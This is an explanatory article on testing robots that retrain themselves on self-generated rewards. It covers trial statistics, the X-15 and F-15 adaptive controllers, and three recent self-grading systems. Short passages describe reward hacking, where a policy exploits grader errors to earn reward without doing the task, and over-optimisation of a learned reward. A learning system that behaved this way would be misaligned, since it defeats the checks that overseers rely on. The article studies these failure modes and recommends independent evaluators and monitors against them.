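# Testing the safety of robots that learn from training signals they generate themselves

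## How a robot trains itself, and what a test of a fixed policy shows

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which robots get their behaviour from data, whereas older robots follow hand-written rules. In most cases the learning stops before the robot is deployed. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), developers usually train the robot's models offline, then freeze them for months or years while the robot's tasks, surroundings and body keep changing.

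A smaller number of robots keep learning while in use. Some of these practise a task, score their own attempts with a learned model or a piece of code, and retrain on the scores. The software that moves the robot's arm may therefore change between Monday and Friday, so a test on Monday doesn't establish how the robot will behave on Friday. Nguyen and colleagues point out that existing safety standards assume a machine with fixed, certified behaviour.

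### Policy, rollout, reward and update

Suppose a two-armed warehouse robot packs mugs into cartons. Its policy is the learned function that turns camera images, joint angles and an instruction into a short sequence of arm movements. Many current robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA) for this, a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task, from start to finish. Training also needs a reward, a number that separates good rollouts from bad ones. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots with the simplest kind of reward, which is 1 if the attempt ended in success and 0 otherwise.

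The grader is the component that scores each attempt, here by judging whether the mug is safely in the carton. It may be a reward model (a network that predicts how good an attempt was), a success detector that examines the camera images, or reward code written by an AI agent. The score is a self-generated training signal if the robot's own system computes it and no person judges each attempt.

An update is a lasting change to the policy, or to a component the policy depends on, that comes from new experience. For example, if a mug slips from the robot's grip, the system might store the slip, retrain the network overnight and load the new weights in the morning. Simply gripping the mug again is ordinary control, not an update, because the next attempt starts from the same policy. The learning process is everything that produces updates: the choice of what to practise, the scoring of attempts,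 the training step and the rule for accepting the result.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes one such process, run on up to 96 robots. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera and joint data from shortly before the end. It searches the fleet's recent successful attempts for the most similar stretches, usually ten of them, and gives those extra weight in training. The policy never imitates the failed movements. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People still labelled every attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, so the training signal was not fully self-generated. The ten robots in *SOP* (2026), which fold laundry, assemble boxes and restock shelves, also depend on human interventions or task-specific rewards. Its developers want learned reward models and automatic success detection to take over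 part of that work.

### The fast loop and the slow loop

Two loops run in a robot of this kind. In the fast loop the policy stays fixed: the robot reads its sensors, the policy returns an action, the arm moves, and the cycle repeats every few milliseconds or seconds. In the slow loop, experience changes the policy. Without its details the slow loop is one line:

*next state = update rule(current state, experience)*

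Nguyen and colleagues divide the robot's state into five components: the policy, the perception system, the memory (including stored skills), the workflow that breaks a task into steps, and the body as the software represents it. A technician who fits a new gripper and recalibrates the arm changes the state, and probably the robot's behaviour, without changing the policy. Nguyen and colleagues' version of the equation also gives the update rule its own settings, which an even slower process can adjust, so the way the robot learns can change too.

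Nguyen and colleagues put the slow outer loop at hours to months, but in *SOP* new weights typically reach the robots within seconds to tens of seconds of leaving the central computer. Each robot loads them at a safe moment, such as between two attempts, so that no rollout mixes two policies. In the 96-robot system, robots may run different versions at the same time, so a tester must specify which robot's policy they are examining and at what time.

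### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the developer freezes the mug-packing policy and runs 300 trials, and the robot fails none of them. A trial is a failure if the robot drops or breaks a mug, or presses harder than a set limit.

Let *p* be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)^300. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 4.9%. At any rate above about 1%, the clean record would have less than a one-in-twenty chance, and in this sense 1% is a 95% upper bound. For *n* clean trials, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, calculate bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, which are common test sizes in robotics.

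If some trials fail, the developer can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard formula that stays valid for small samples. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. In *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), the buyer of a policy accepts it only if this bound is below the failure rate the buyer can tolerate.

The formula holds only under conditions that a warehouse may not meet. GS and colleagues require independent trials from one unchanging distribution, which they achieve in simulation by resetting everything to a new random start each time. Real trials often share an operator, a set-up or one long session. Gao and colleagues warn that such trials can be correlated, in which case 300 of them provide less information than the formula assumes. They add that the bound gives no assurance once conditions change. For example, a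 bound from tests with ceramic mugs under bright lamps would not apply to glass mugs at dusk.

Medical researchers have used the same rule of thumb for drug trials that recorded no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, cautions that zero events do not show that a drug is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. The same question applies to robot tests. If the inspection camera misses hairline cracks, 300 trials with no recorded breakage put an upper bound only on the rate of visible breakage.

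So the result holds only for that policy, hardware, controllers and mix of mugs and cartons, and for failures as the test defined and detected them. Within those limits it is informative, but 1% is a loose bound. A robot that packs 1,000 mugs a day could fail ten times a day and stay within that bound. To lower it to one failure in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Research tests are much smaller. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 120 trials per task for each policy it evaluates, and its best success rate, 99.2%, corresponds to one failure. If those 120 trials were independent, the upper bound on that policy's failure rate is about 3.9%.

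If the robot updates its policy once a day, the developer needs 365 × 300 = 109,500 trials a year to give each new policy its own 300 trials. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, an automated test station that runs about 850 attempts at opening and closing drawers in a day. At that pace, each daily test takes eight and a half hours, and a year's tests would occupy one station for 129 days. The tea and cocktail making in the trials of Wang and colleagues takes longer, at three to five minutes per attempt, so 300 attempts would take 15 to 25 hours, not counting cleanup.

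Even 109,500 trials would not give 95% confidence in the whole year, because each test has a 5% risk of passing a policy that fails more than 1% of the time. To hold the risk of any such mistake over 365 tests to 5%, the developer must divide that 5% among the tests. This means running 886 trials without a failure for each update, or about 323,000 over the year.

The risk of an accident accumulates in a similar way. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Who Improves the Robot?* that the chance of at least one safety violation over many rounds of learning is at most the sum of the limits for the single rounds. A 1% limit for each day adds up to 365% over a year, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed 100%. The rounds don't need to be independent, but each limit must be valid for the robot as it was in that round.

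Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still obtain a valid confidence interval. That interval, too, applies to only one policy. Gao and colleagues note that a learned simulator may need checking again after a policy update, even if the simulator hasn't changed, because the updated policy may reach situations outside the data that developers used to check the simulator.

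### Why the result does not carry over

**The policy changes.** The 300 trials tested a policy that the robot no longer uses. Most of Monday's evidence may still apply if Tuesday's policy differs little from Monday's, but someone has to show how much a given change in the network can change the failure rate, and the trial record contains no evidence on that. Average success is a poor guide because an update can raise it and still erase a rarely used behaviour that matters for safety, such as backing away when a hand enters the carton.

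A robot's practice is risky, and a test of the finished policy doesn't measure that risk. To find a faster grip, the mug-packing robot has to try grips that may fail, perhaps with people nearby. Zhou and colleagues observe that a policy can be safe after training and still have caused harm while it gathered experience. They count rejected candidates, recovery after failures and resetting the scene as part of the total risk.

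**An error in the training signal can feed later updates.** If a grader mistakes a cracked mug for an intact one, an ordinary test records one wrong result, but a robot that learns from the grader's score is also rewarded for a harmful grip. The next policy uses that grip more often, its rollouts enter the training data, and the acceptance rule may approve the change because it relies on the same faulty score. Training can also favor behavior that exploits such errors to earn reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

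**Runtime monitors are calibrated to a particular policy.** Many robots carry a runtime monitor, which watches the robot while it acts and raises an alarm or triggers an intervention. Developers set its alarm threshold using rollouts from one policy. A new policy leads the robot into different situations, and if the monitor uses the policy's internal signals, those change too. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask for recalibration on data from the updated system. Until then, the monitor's measured rates of false alarms and missed failures apply only to the old policy.

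### Freezing the policy between releases

The conventional answer to all this is to keep the working robot from learning. The warehouse robot runs a frozen policy and records its rollouts. The developer trains a candidate on other machines, tests it, and ships it as a new release. In the process Gao and colleagues describe, candidate weights must pass validation before release, and each robot then checks that the new policy works with its cameras, controllers, monitors and safety filters before switching over. If the release goes wrong, the operator restores the whole earlier configuration, since old weights may not work with new filters.

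This solves a large part of the problem. No untested policy acts on its own, every robot runs a known version, and the 300-trial bound applies to the software in use as long as conditions stay as they were in the test. The monitors can get new thresholds before the switch. This ought to be the default for a robot near people, and anyone proposing continuous learning instead should have to justify it.

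The argument against freezing a policy is that the robot adapts slowly when conditions change. Wang and colleagues object that a cycle of collecting data, training offline and redeploying cannot use new experience at once. *SOP* reports that, starting from a policy trained on half the usual data, 80 more hours of human demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of the robots' own practice with continuous updates raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. This is good evidence that data from the robot's own attempts is valuable. It is weaker evidence against freezing, because a robot running a frozen policy can also record its failures for a developer to train on later. A more direct comparison in the same paper favours continuous updating over the offline cycle with the same training methods, but the experiments generally ran for about three hours, so they do not show what a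 warehouse would lose by waiting a week for a tested release.

A developer who freezes the policy between updates must still retest each new version. This encourages fewer, larger updates, each of which departs further from the last tested policy. Testing a monthly release with 300 trials takes 3,600 trials a year, which is manageable, but the robot then works for up to a month with faults already evident in its own records.

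Practicing in a fenced test hall shifts the danger of data collection to equipment and trained staff, which is a real improvement but doesn't eliminate harm. The hall will also lack some of the clutter and people of the actual warehouse, while data from the warehouse contain little about grips that the frozen policy never tries. If the developer uses a more exploratory policy to fill that gap, those trials need their own authorization. Zhou and colleagues distinguish acceptance, which determines whether later training builds on a change, from release, which permits physical operation under stated conditions, including restricted trials that only gather evidence.

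If the success detector that supplied the reward mistakes cracked mugs for successes and also scores the 300 trials, it will repeat the error there and the bound will be worthless. Gao and colleagues advise against letting a grader that served as the training reward judge the final policy, and recommend other sensors, independent judges or a sample of human labels. Zhou and colleagues go further and call for an independent evaluator, a set of tests and a scoring rule that the learning process cannot read, train on or change. Even with these protections, a developer who adjusts the training after every failed release test gradually fits the policy to the test, so some trials have to stay out of the development cycle altogether.

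## Aircraft whose controllers adapted in flight: the X-15 and NASA's F-15

Aircraft engineers dealt with controllers that change after testing decades before robot developers did. Speed and altitude alter how strongly a control surface turns an aircraft, so a setting that works in thin air can make the aircraft shake in dense air. An adaptive controller compensates by changing its own settings during flight. Two NASA programmes, about four decades apart, left detailed records of piloted flights with such controllers. Both controllers were far simpler than a warehouse robot's policy, but they changed themselves continuously, without an acceptance test (a check that a proposed update must pass) before each change.

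### How the MH-96 set its own gains

The X-15 was a single-seat rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to about 45,000 feet and released. It could fly at six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet (107 km), where there is almost no air. NASA and the US Air Force flew three of them between 1959 and 1968. Only the third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive control system from Minneapolis-Honeywell.

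The MH-96 adjusted gains, each of which sets how many degrees a control surface moves for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. The gain must be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain in dense air makes the aircraft overcorrect, first one way and then the other.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system found the right value. The pilot's stick movement went into a simple model of how the aircraft ought to rotate, and the controller acted on the difference between the model's rotation rate and the measured one. It raised the gain until the control loop just began to oscillate, a level that engineers call the critical gain. A filter picked out movement at the frequency where the loop tends to oscillate, and a circuit compared its size with a fixed reference:

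*gain error = size of the filtered oscillation − reference*

Small motors turned the gain down if the result was positive and up if it was negative. The method did not need airspeed measurements or accurate aerodynamic data.

The measured oscillation had the same role as a robot's self-generated training signal, and it could also be wrong. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes two kinds of error. Turbulence, electrical noise or brisk stick movements could contain the filter's frequency, which made the gain fall too low. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so the gain rose past its critical value and the loop became unstable. The control surfaces then swung back and forth at their top speed in a self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle.

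A limit cycle was especially dangerous in the X-15 because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch (nose up or down) and roll. NASA reports two flights on which pitch control used all of the surfaces' available movement and the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

Before the system flew, the engineers connected the real hardware to an analogue computer and a full-size working copy of the X-15's controls, and simulated complete missions. These tests exposed several faults. For example, a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to switch off the small rockets that steer the aircraft above the atmosphere. The engineers added a filter to prevent this and changed the switching rule.

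The system had only two persistent failures in 65 flights. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain systems of the other two X-15s for flight above the atmosphere and for re-entry, and rated the two types similarly in denser air. Before its last flight, the X-15-3 had flown 64 times without the loss of the aircraft. If all the flights were alike, the formula for clean trials gives a 95% upper bound of 4.6% on the chance of a loss per flight.

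### The flight of 15 November 1967

The 65th flight carried a moving probe in a wingtip pod, which the team was operating on a high-altitude flight for the first time. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, based on the accident board's report. The B-52 released the X-15, flown by Major Michael Adams, at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's electric motor began to arc. The disturbance spread through the aircraft's electrical system and lasted for nearly three minutes.

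Adams reported two warning lights, one for the computer that fed his flight instruments. He then switched his main attitude instrument to a precision mode and began rocking the wings, as planned. He rocked them past the planned angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right.

Meanwhile the electrical noise had reached the MH-96. According to Thompson and Welsh, it repeatedly drove the gains below their critical level and slowed their return. At lower altitude this would have mattered little, since the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the average gain to control the steering rockets. It armed them at the 90% level and disarmed them at 60%, because a high gain normally meant that the control surfaces had little air to act on. The noise kept lowering the gain even in thin air, so the rockets were off for most of the flight above the atmosphere.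 Adams had no light or gauge to warn him. Whenever he began a scheduled manoeuvre, the rockets happened to have just switched on again, so the aircraft responded and the fault stayed hidden.

At 10:33:05, after the aircraft had passed its highest point, Adams switched to a left-hand stick that worked a separate set of manual rocket controls. He apparently misread his instrument and turned the nose further from the direction of flight. The aircraft was flying sideways as it descended through 240,000 feet, and it went into a spin.

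The X-15 came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, in an upside-down dive. During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation had masked the oscillation that normally lowers the gains, and all the gains had risen to their maximum. The air was getting denser quickly as the aircraft fell, so the pitch gain needed to drop, but the pitch loop became unstable, which stopped the MH-96 from reducing the gain. From 10:34:37 the tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, and Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and he was killed.

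### Separating the causes

The accident began with an electrical fault. According to NASA (2015), the probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, but its off-the-shelf motor contained a high-voltage part, unknown to the designers, that arced in the thin air higher up. Barshi and colleagues blame management for not requiring environmental tests of equipment it considered non-critical.

The display made matters worse because one instrument had two modes and did not show which one was active. After Adams took manual control, he moved the controls as if the instrument were in its normal mode, although he had selected the precision mode.

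Adams made mistakes under an extreme workload. He didn't correct the sideways drift, and he left the MH-96 engaged when he changed to the manual stick. Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. The accident board also suspected that Adams was susceptible to vertigo, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation impaired him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They put more weight on ground control, which told him he was looking "real good" despite erratic data and his reports of malfunctions. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it.

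The adaptive system first converted electrical noise into a loss of steering, and later produced the limit cycle whose loads destroyed the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh don't blame the system alone, since separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster actuators, would have prevented the final instability. But they add that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because in theory it should have coped with such conditions. It worked as designed, but the design did not allow for this combination of events. That verdict seems fair, because although the MH-96 did not start the accident, Adams would have had some chance after the spin without its limit cycle.

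In NASA's account, Jeb Orr, an engineer who took part in the agency's later review of the accident, remarks that designers who relied only on simulation may not have found this problem. A simulation covers only the situations that someone chooses to run. Orr used an older method called describing-function analysis, which approximates a nonlinear part, such as an actuator at its speed limit, by a gain that depends on the size of the movement. The method then calculates whether the loop can sustain an oscillation, covering a whole range of amplitudes at once.

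### What a proof of stability covers

After the X-15, control theorists looked for adaptation rules with a mathematical guarantee of stability. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures how far the system is from where it should be. If that quantity can never increase, the system's error can't grow without limit.

A textbook example has one adjustable setting. Let *e* be the difference between the aircraft's rotation rate and the rate the reference model calls for. Let *w* be the difference between the controller's setting and its unknown ideal value, and let *s* be the measured signal that the setting multiplies. Suppose that

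*rate of change of e = −a·e + w·s*

where *a* is a positive number. The designer chooses this rule for adapting the setting, with a positive learning rate *g*:

*rate of change of w = −g·e·s*

The proof uses *V* = *e*²/2 + *w*²/(2*g*), whose rate of change is *e*(−*a·e* + *w·s*) − *w·e·s*. The two terms that contain *w* cancel, which leaves −*a·e*². This is never positive, so *V* never increases and neither *e* nor *w* can grow without limit. If the signals stay bounded, the error also shrinks towards zero, but the setting might not reach its ideal value. The proof assumes that the ideal value is constant, that the equation has the right form, and that the surfaces can always do what the controller commands.

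The last assumption failed in the X-15. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky propose a controller that accounts for the limits on how far control surfaces can move. When a surface reaches its limit, part of the error comes from the limit, and changing the controller's settings can't remove it. Their controller calculates that part and adapts only to the rest. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, then made one tail surface suddenly lose 80% of its effectiveness. The simulated MH-96 lost control, while the new controller recovered and finished the manoeuvre.

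From this they conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers, which goes well beyond their evidence. A weakened tail surface is very different from what happened in 1967, when noise lowered the gains, the rockets switched off and a pilot misread an instrument. Their mathematics also covers limits on how far a surface can move but not how fast, and the X-15's tail was oscillating at its maximum speed. The proof is useful, but it covers only the limits and faults in its equations.

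### A neural network that learned during the flight

In 2006 NASA tested a more ambitious design, the Intelligent Flight Control System, on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The system was meant to keep an aircraft flyable after damage or a jammed control surface. NASA's Ames Research Center developed the concepts. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* lists West Virginia University, Georgia Tech and Texas A&M as the academic partners.

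The aircraft had a conventional controller with fixed settings, and the network added a correction to the controller's commands. A reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick movements. The error signal was the difference between that response and the measured one. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* calls the method "direct adaptive" because the network reduces this error without identifying what caused it.

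Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes separate networks for pitch, roll and yaw. Each network multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added up the results. The pitch network had seven weights. Three in effect retuned the existing pitch controller, one applied to the angle at which the aircraft met the air, two applied to signals from roll and yaw, and one applied to a constant. Every 0.0125 seconds, the system changed each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input, the same core rule as in the textbook proof. A damping term pulled the weights back towards zero.

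Testing before flight couldn't cover every state of this network, because the weights at any moment depended on all the errors so far, which in turn depended on the damage, the weather and the pilot. Dividing each of the seven pitch weights into only ten levels gives ten million combinations. Simulating each combination for one second, at a single speed and altitude, would take 116 days. That would still leave out the other two networks and the order in which the weights changed.

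### How the F-15 team checked the learning

The team therefore restricted what the network could do. The network ignored errors inside a dead zone, which the engineers set at 120% of the errors they had seen in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres without a failure. It would therefore learn little while the aircraft was healthy. Fixed limits on the weights capped the network's authority. The network ran on a research computer with no backup, while the limits and safety monitors ran on the redundant computers that flew the aircraft.

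The engineers measured stability margins, meaning how much the control loop could change before it became unstable. They calculated these from the response as the pilot moved the stick at a range of frequencies. With the most severe simulated failure and no adaptation, the gain margin was 0.6 decibels, so a further drop of about 7% in the loop's gain would have made the aircraft unstable. With the mildest failure, the gain could drop by about 46% before the aircraft became unstable.

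A stability margin applies to only one set of weights. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, a companion paper by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes on a jammed tail surface, analysed the adaptive aircraft with its weights fixed at their values at the end of a task. The network would have kept changing after that, so the analysis describes it only at that point, just as a test of a learning robot describes the robot only as it was when tested.

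A detector of unfamiliar inputs can monitor such a network while it learns and raise an alarm when the current inputs and errors fall outside the region covered by earlier tests. But real damage makes almost everything unfamiliar, and the network is there to handle damage. Always switching learning off when the alarm sounds would therefore remove the benefit of learning, but the alarm offers little protection if learning continues.

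A confidence estimate treats each weight as uncertain and calculates how much the network's correction would vary across the weights that fit the recent data. A wide spread is a reason to trust the correction less. But a narrow spread shows only that the data agree with one another, and if a sensor is wrong, the network can be consistently wrong too.

### What happened in the air

The team increased the simulated failures in steps and flew each one without adaptation before trying it with the network engaged. In the first type of test, the software changed how the small forward wings responded, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth reports that learning improved the stability margins and made the aircraft follow the reference model more closely. However, the network's weights kept changing for as long as the pilot manoeuvred. The error signal also didn't measure stability,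 so once the aircraft followed the model well enough, the network had no means of widening the margins further.

The tests with a jammed tail surface gave mixed results. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where lower numbers are better and ratings below 4 are good. With no failure, the F-15 scored 2 or 3. On the first attempt with a jammed surface and no adaptation, one pilot gave ratings of 6 and 5. When he flew the same failure again on a later date, he gave two ratings of 3.

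Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that, before the network could adapt, pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll caused by the jammed surface. Switching on the network brought no consistent improvement. The pilots said that pitch control was better, but the aircraft now tended to oscillate in roll as they tried to correct it. The pilots and the network were both compensating for the same fault, and the diagonal movements may have affected the network's learning by making pitch and roll errors rise and fall together.

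These results show that neither the limits nor the monitors could ensure that a correction would help. The limits restricted how large a wrong correction could be, and the monitors checked for unsafe operation.

### Which ideas carry over to robots

NASA drew on the X-15 analysis for its heavy rocket, the Space Launch System. A fixed controller provides the basic control, and a simple adaptive part strengthens its response when the rocket strays from its intended motion and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA reports that an F/A-18 aircraft flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories in 2013 to test this design. The designers accepted a less flexible adaptation rule because they could relate it directly to classical stability margins.

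A robot developer can copy that arrangement. The mug-packing robot's policy can learn new grips while separate software, which learning cannot change, caps the arm's speed and force. The developer should also find out which other components depend on values that learning changes. In the X-15, the gain also switched the rockets, and a robot may have a monitor or task planner that depends on the policy's internal signals. The developer should test new equipment with the complete robot, in the conditions where it will work. The tests should include warehouse staff, who will adjust to the robot's behavior much as the F-15 pilots adjusted to a jammed tail.

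The mathematics transfers less well. An aircraft's rotation depends on a few measured quantities, in equations whose form engineers know. The F-15's reference model also supplied a correct response at every instant, so the error could be calculated 80 times a second. A robot that packs mugs using camera images has no such model, and its reward may be a single 0 or 1 at the end of an attempt. Limits on the weights don't help much either. Each of the F-15's weights had a known effect on a control command, but a vision-language-action model has so many weights that a small change spread across them can alter its behaviour in ways nobody can identify by inspecting them. A stability proof can still cover the low-level controller that moves the robot's joints, but it can't establish that the policy has chosen a grip that won't break the mug.

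## Robots that grade their own practice: three recent systems

A robot that folds shirts has no equivalent of the F-15's reference model to supply an error signal, so to practise alone it needs another way to tell good attempts from bad ones. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that retraining a model on its own attempts already works where a computer can check the answer, as it can for many language-model tasks. For robots, according to the survey, success depends on judging each attempt reliably and retraining the model without weakening its general abilities.

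Three recent systems get their training signal in different ways. In the first, the robot's model predicts how many steps remain before the goal. The second, RECAP, estimates how much each action helped. In the third, ENPIRE, an AI agent writes a program that inspects the result. All three made robots markedly better at their tasks, but the work left to people differs greatly among them.

### Counting down the steps to the goal

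Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, came closest to a robot that grades itself. Their project, which ended at Google DeepMind in April 2024, started from PaLI, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on images and text from the web. They trained it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, mostly under human control. The model learned to copy the actions in each recording and to predict how many time steps remained until the goal. Training it to make these predictions needed no extra labels, because the remaining steps can be counted in a finished recording.

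Let *d* be the number of remaining steps that the model expects, given the current camera image and the goal. The reward for an action is the fall in that number:

*reward = d(before the action) − d(after the action)*

The same prediction serves as the success detector:

*success if d ≤ s*

where *s* is a very small number of steps. The demonstrators in the recordings get one step closer with each step, so a reward of 1 means roughly their pace and a reward of 2 means twice as fast.

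Suppose the mug-packing robot uses this method with *s* = 2 and predicts 9, 8, 6, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 during one attempt. The mug slips during the third action, and the robot catches it. Training uses the return rather than the single rewards. The return is the current reward plus later rewards, each multiplied by 0.9 for every step of delay.

| Action | Steps left, before and after | Reward | Return |
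|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 → 8 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 8 → 6 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 3 (slip) | 6 → 10 | −4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 10 → 8 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 8 → 6 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 6 → 4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 4 → 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

REINFORCE, a standard training rule, makes each action more likely in proportion to its return. The slip has a positive return because a good recovery followed it, so this one attempt makes the slip slightly more likely. A firm grip at the same moment would have taken the prediction from 6 to 4 to 2, for a return of 3.8. Averaged over many attempts, firm grips therefore become more likely relative to loose ones. Without the discount, the rewards add up to 7, the first prediction minus the last, so a robot can't accumulate reward by repeatedly dropping and catching the mug.

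Ghasemipour and colleagues also show what the formula favours in the long run. Write *V* for −*d* and *γ* for the discount of 0.9. Then

*reward = (1 − γ)·V(after) + [γ·V(after) − V(before)]*

The part in square brackets doesn't change which policy is best. The rest of the formula is a penalty at every step, equal to one tenth of the predicted number of steps remaining. The robot therefore does best by moving quickly into situations from which the demonstrators would soon have finished. This helps safety somewhat, because it keeps the robot near situations that the demonstrators handled well, but the formula has no term for force or for a hand in the way. If a hard shove and a gentle push leave the mug in the same place, the robot earns more reward for the shove when it gets the mug there sooner.

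A separate, frozen copy of the model computes the rewards and detects success. Later training therefore can't shift this grader in the policy's favour, but any error the grader starts with lasts for the whole run. Each round collects 1,024 time steps, makes 16 small updates to the policy, and discards the data. At five actions a second, the fastest rate in these experiments, one robot collects that much data in about three and a half minutes, so rounds come too quickly to run 300 test trials between them.

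### What the practice achieved

The real robots push coloured blocks around a flat board, following instructions such as "move the blue cube to the green star". Three or four of them practised for about 20 hours over five days. Their success rate rose from 62–63% to 87–88%, although practice added only about 3% to the number of attempts of this type recorded in the full set of demonstrations. In a simulated version, using 10% more robot time for practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

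The researchers then replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which appeared in none of the robot recordings. A banana pushed in the wrong place spins instead of moving forward. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate had risen from 63% to 85%, and the policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or tips. The grader was also judging a task outside its robot training. Its earlier training on web images and text seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers used a grader with the same design but without that earlier training, practice brought little improvement unless the set of demonstrations was large.

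One person watched all the robots, put back blocks that fell off the board, and reshuffled any board that hadn't been reshuffled for a few minutes. The operator could end an attempt if a station got stuck, but did not provide success labels. The robots therefore generated all of their own training signal, but they practiced under supervision and with objects that could do little harm.

In a simulated task where two arms fit a peg into a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end, so the researchers added a small reward from the simulator when it had. A real robot would have no simulator to provide that reward. The researchers also found that success can fall if practice continues past its best point, and they suspect that the policy over-optimises the reward. To notice the peak, a developer needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the reward.

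### RECAP: marking which actions helped

In RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence, a person judges whether each attempt succeeded, and the system estimates how much each part of the attempt contributed to the result. In *π*0.6*, first released in November 2025, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues used RECAP to train a vision-language-action model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. One attempt lasts 5 to 15 minutes and involves thousands of small movements, so a label of "failed" at the end doesn't show which movements went wrong.

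A value function, here a smaller network with 670 million parameters, fills that gap by predicting the total reward still to come. The robot loses 1 point for each step and takes a large additional penalty if it fails. On successful attempts, the value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining, much like the countdown in Ghasemipour and colleagues' system. Unlike that countdown, the value function also learns from failures.

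The advantage of an action measures whether things went better than the value function expected:

*advantage = rewards over the next N steps + V(after) − V(before)*

Suppose the value function expects 200 more steps to fold a shirt. Fifty steps later it expects another 130, so the robot is ahead of schedule, and the advantage is −50 − 130 + 200 = 20. If a sleeve has crumpled and it now expects 190, the advantage is −50 − 190 + 200 = −40. (The real system rescales these numbers so that long and short tasks are comparable.)

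RECAP compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and converts it to a positive or negative mark. During training, the policy's input includes this mark as the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both good and bad movements and learns which mark goes with each. When the robot is deployed, the policy always receives the positive mark, so it produces the kind of movement that earned that mark in training, and the value function doesn't run on the robot.

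This approach rests on a theorem that a policy performs at least as well as the one that collected the data if it gives more weight to actions that are more likely to be improvements. But the theorem describes an ideal policy with correct advantages, and a network trained on a few hundred attempts only approximates it. In the box task, throughput fell after the first round of training and then doubled in the second. A developer who ran an acceptance test after the first round would have had good reason to reject that update, and might then have missed the later gain.

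People still reset the scene and do much of the grading. They judge each attempt against written criteria, such as whether the shirt is neatly folded or the box is damaged. An operator may also take over during an attempt to demonstrate a correction, and the training then marks every action in it as positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the task.

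### What RECAP's numbers count

The main measure is throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. Training on the robots' own experience more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate for espresso and for a varied mix of laundry, the hardest laundry task. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robots also ran for long stretches, making espresso for 13 hours and folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

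The team left out the corrections when training on T-shirts. Four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and throughput rose by half. Another experiment targeted one fault. The researchers laid out each shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it badly, and they required the collar to be centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. So developers can train away a known fault with a modest amount of practice.

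These numbers require careful interpretation in a safety case because a robot that runs out of time counts the same as one that spills boiling water. Most of the failures in box assembly were timeouts, and the penalty for each extra step encourages speed. Halving the failure rate may have made the robots safer, but confirming that would require a separate count of harmful failures.

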